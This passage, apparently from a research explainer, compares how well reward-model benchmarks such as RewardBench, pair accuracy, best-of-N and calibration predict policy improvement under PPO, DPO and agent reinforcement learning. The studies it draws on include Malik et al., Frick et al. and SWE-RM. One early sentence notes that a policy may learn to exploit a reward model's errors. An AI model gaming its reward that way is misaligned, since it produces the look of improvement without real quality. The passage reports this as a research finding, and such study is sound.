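| Trained only on UltraFeedback responses | 0.31 | 58.7% |
| Correct scores, squeezed together | 0.11 | 100% |

The squeezed scores improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the data, one reward model did better than training directly on the correct scores, which had a variance of 0.26. This advantage doesn't last, because quality stops rising sooner under an imperfect reward model than under the correct scores, and may fall as the policy learns to exploit the reward model's errors.

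After one pass, the improvement in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses, and 0.94 with an average of the two. These correlations come from only six reward models, one of which was built to combine perfect accuracy with low variance, so the negative correlation doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful. Razin and colleagues make the same point and note that the relationship changes with the choice of reward models. They found similar results with a smaller policy and with a different definition of true quality.

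They also used four public reward models, with RewardBench scores from 65.4 to 90.9, to train several Pythia and Llama 3.2 policies. Which reward model improved quality the most depended on the policy. RM-Gemma-2B had the lowest RewardBench score, but its scores had the highest variance for every policy, and training with it raised those scores the most. True quality didn't rise correspondingly, because the reward model was too inaccurate. High variance makes the policy change quickly, but the reward model must also be accurate for the change to improve quality.

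### PPO with 17 reward models

Malik and colleagues tested 17 reward models by using them to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with PPO. Before this training, the model averaged 54.1 on the nine tasks. The table compares the PPO results with those from best-of-16 selection, which used a different group of tasks, so scores should only be compared within a column.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
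|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same origin as the policy, similar training prompts | 9 | 49.8 to 68.5 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Same, but deliberately bad | 3 | 6.1 to 41.4 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Same origin, different training prompts | 2 | 65.8 to 67.1 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Different origin | 3 | 69.5 to 72.6 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

Among the nine well-matched reward models, scores on RewardBench 2 varied by nearly 19 points, but results after PPO varied by only 1.2. The correlation between the two was −0.26, which for nine models is no evidence of a relationship. RewardBench 2 did identify the very poor reward models, but it didn't distinguish adequate ones from good ones.

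Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint for each reward model over a range of training settings, which may have made the reward models look more alike. A reward model that improved the policy at first and then damaged it would still be judged by the policy at its best.

The three reward models with a different origin from the policy did best on RewardBench 2 and in best-of-16 selection, but training the policy with them improved it little. The one with the highest scores on both measures raised the policy's score only from 54.1 to 54.5. All three started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which still shares a base model with the policy.

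Different training data can't explain the whole loss. One of the three reward models was trained on the same preference data and with the same main settings as two of the well-matched ones. The policy trained against it with PPO scored 56.4, while the policies trained against the other two scored 59.5 and 60.3. A weaker penalty for moving away from the starting policy didn't close the gap. Low reward variance on the policy's responses could be part of the explanation, but that is a guess.

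Without the three deliberately bad reward models, PPO results have a correlation of −0.72 with RewardBench 2 scores and −0.81 with scores on the original RewardBench, which uses pairs. Testing on sets instead of pairs therefore didn't make higher scores predict better PPO results. The negative correlations mostly reflect the high-scoring models with a different origin, so they don't mean that developers should prefer low scores.

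Wen and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.6 between accuracy and PPO results, but their reward models all shared an origin, so the finding may not apply to a developer choosing among public reward models from different sources. Malik and colleagues recommend applying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to one's own starting model instead of using the published reward model directly.

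### Human votes on DPO-trained policies

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, found better evidence for pair accuracy. They used each of nine high-performing reward models to train a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The copies competed on Chatbot Arena alongside three unmodified language models, and users cast 12,190 votes without knowing which model had written which answer.

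The researchers also scored the reward models on their benchmark described earlier, which includes 16,038 pairs labelled by Chatbot Arena users. Of the benchmark's measures based on human preferences, pair accuracy predicted the votes best, with a correlation of 0.77. The correlation rose to about 0.80 when the researchers gave more weight to the prompt categories where a reward model did worst. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the votes.

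Nine reward models are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% interval around 0.77 runs from about 0.22 to 0.95, and even that is too narrow, because the researchers picked the best of many measures after seeing the results. The policies were also fairly similar. The best and worst were 44 points apart on the Elo scale, so users would prefer the best to the worst about 56% of the time. Four of the nine had slightly lower ratings than the model they started from.

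Spearman's and Kendall's rank correlations predicted almost nothing in this study, but that isn't evidence against effective accuracy. The researchers used the reward models to rank 20 language models by how often their answers won, then compared that ranking with the one from human votes. A reward model can rank the language models correctly while scoring many individual answers wrongly, because its errors partly average out over thousands of pairs.

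In another part of the study, Frick and colleagues came closer to comparing pairs with sets by measuring pair accuracy and best-of-32 performance on the same collections of correct and incorrect responses. At least for DPO training, pair accuracy generally had a higher correlation with the votes than success at picking the top response did.

The training method helps explain why pair accuracy did well. Each reward model scored 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. The highest-scored response became the preferred one in a pair, and a response from a randomly chosen position in the ranking became the rejected one. The reward model was therefore used only to order responses, which is the ability pair accuracy measures. DPO used only the resulting labels, not the sizes of the score gaps, so low reward variance couldn't slow training down.

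The test pairs also resembled the final evaluation unusually closely, because those pairs, the final votes and most of the training prompts all came from Chatbot Arena. Frick and colleagues acknowledge that PPO might need a reward model with different properties than DPO does, because PPO keeps generating new responses during training. Their results support using pair accuracy to choose a reward model for DPO, especially when the pairs come from the intended users, but don't contradict the evidence from PPO.

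### Equal selection, different training results

*SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) compared selection and reinforcement learning using AI agents that fix software bugs. Its reward models read the full record of an agent's attempt and estimate the probability that the attempt fixed the bug. Two early versions raised the success rate by 4.7% and 4.5% when used to pick from several attempts at each bug. An agent trained with the first version's scores as its reward improved steadily, but training with the second became unstable and eventually collapsed.

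Selection depends only on the attempt with the highest score, whereas training uses all the scores. Suppose an agent makes four attempts and only the first is correct. Some algorithms reward each attempt according to how far its score is above the average for the group:

| Attempt | Scores from model 1 | Relative to average | Scores from model 2 | Relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.95 | +0.61 | 0.95 | +0.44 |
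| Wrong | 0.20 | −0.14 | 0.90 | +0.39 |
| Wrong | 0.10 | −0.24 | 0.10 | −0.41 |
| Wrong | 0.10 | −0.24 | 0.10 | −0.41 |

Both reward models score the correct attempt above every wrong one, so each has 100% top-1 accuracy and 100% pair accuracy. But training a policy with model 2 would reinforce one of the wrong attempts almost as strongly as the correct one.

Shum and colleagues identify two measures on which their early versions differed. The version that trained well had a calibration error about a third as large, so its scores were closer to the true probabilities of success. It also better separated successful attempts from failed ones, with an area under the ROC curve 0.095 higher. For selection, however, Wen and colleagues found that calibration error was a poor predictor.

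Unlike within-set pair accuracy, the area under the curve here pools attempts at all 500 bugs. A reward model can therefore raise it by recognising which bugs are easy, just as judges could raise their overall correlation in Landesberg's study.

A later experiment also trained an agent with a poorly calibrated reward model that was about as good at selection as the final one, SWE-RM. That agent solved 12.0% of tasks on SWE-Bench Live (Lite), compared with 20.4% for the agent trained with SWE-RM. On Terminal Bench, which tests agents on command-line tasks, the agents scored 15.0% and 31.3%, respectively.

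These differences are large, but the reward models in each comparison differed in both calibration and how well they separated success from failure, so the experiments can't show which property made training fail. They do show that a developer can't rely on best-of-N results to choose a reward model for reinforcement learning, even when the tasks are the same.
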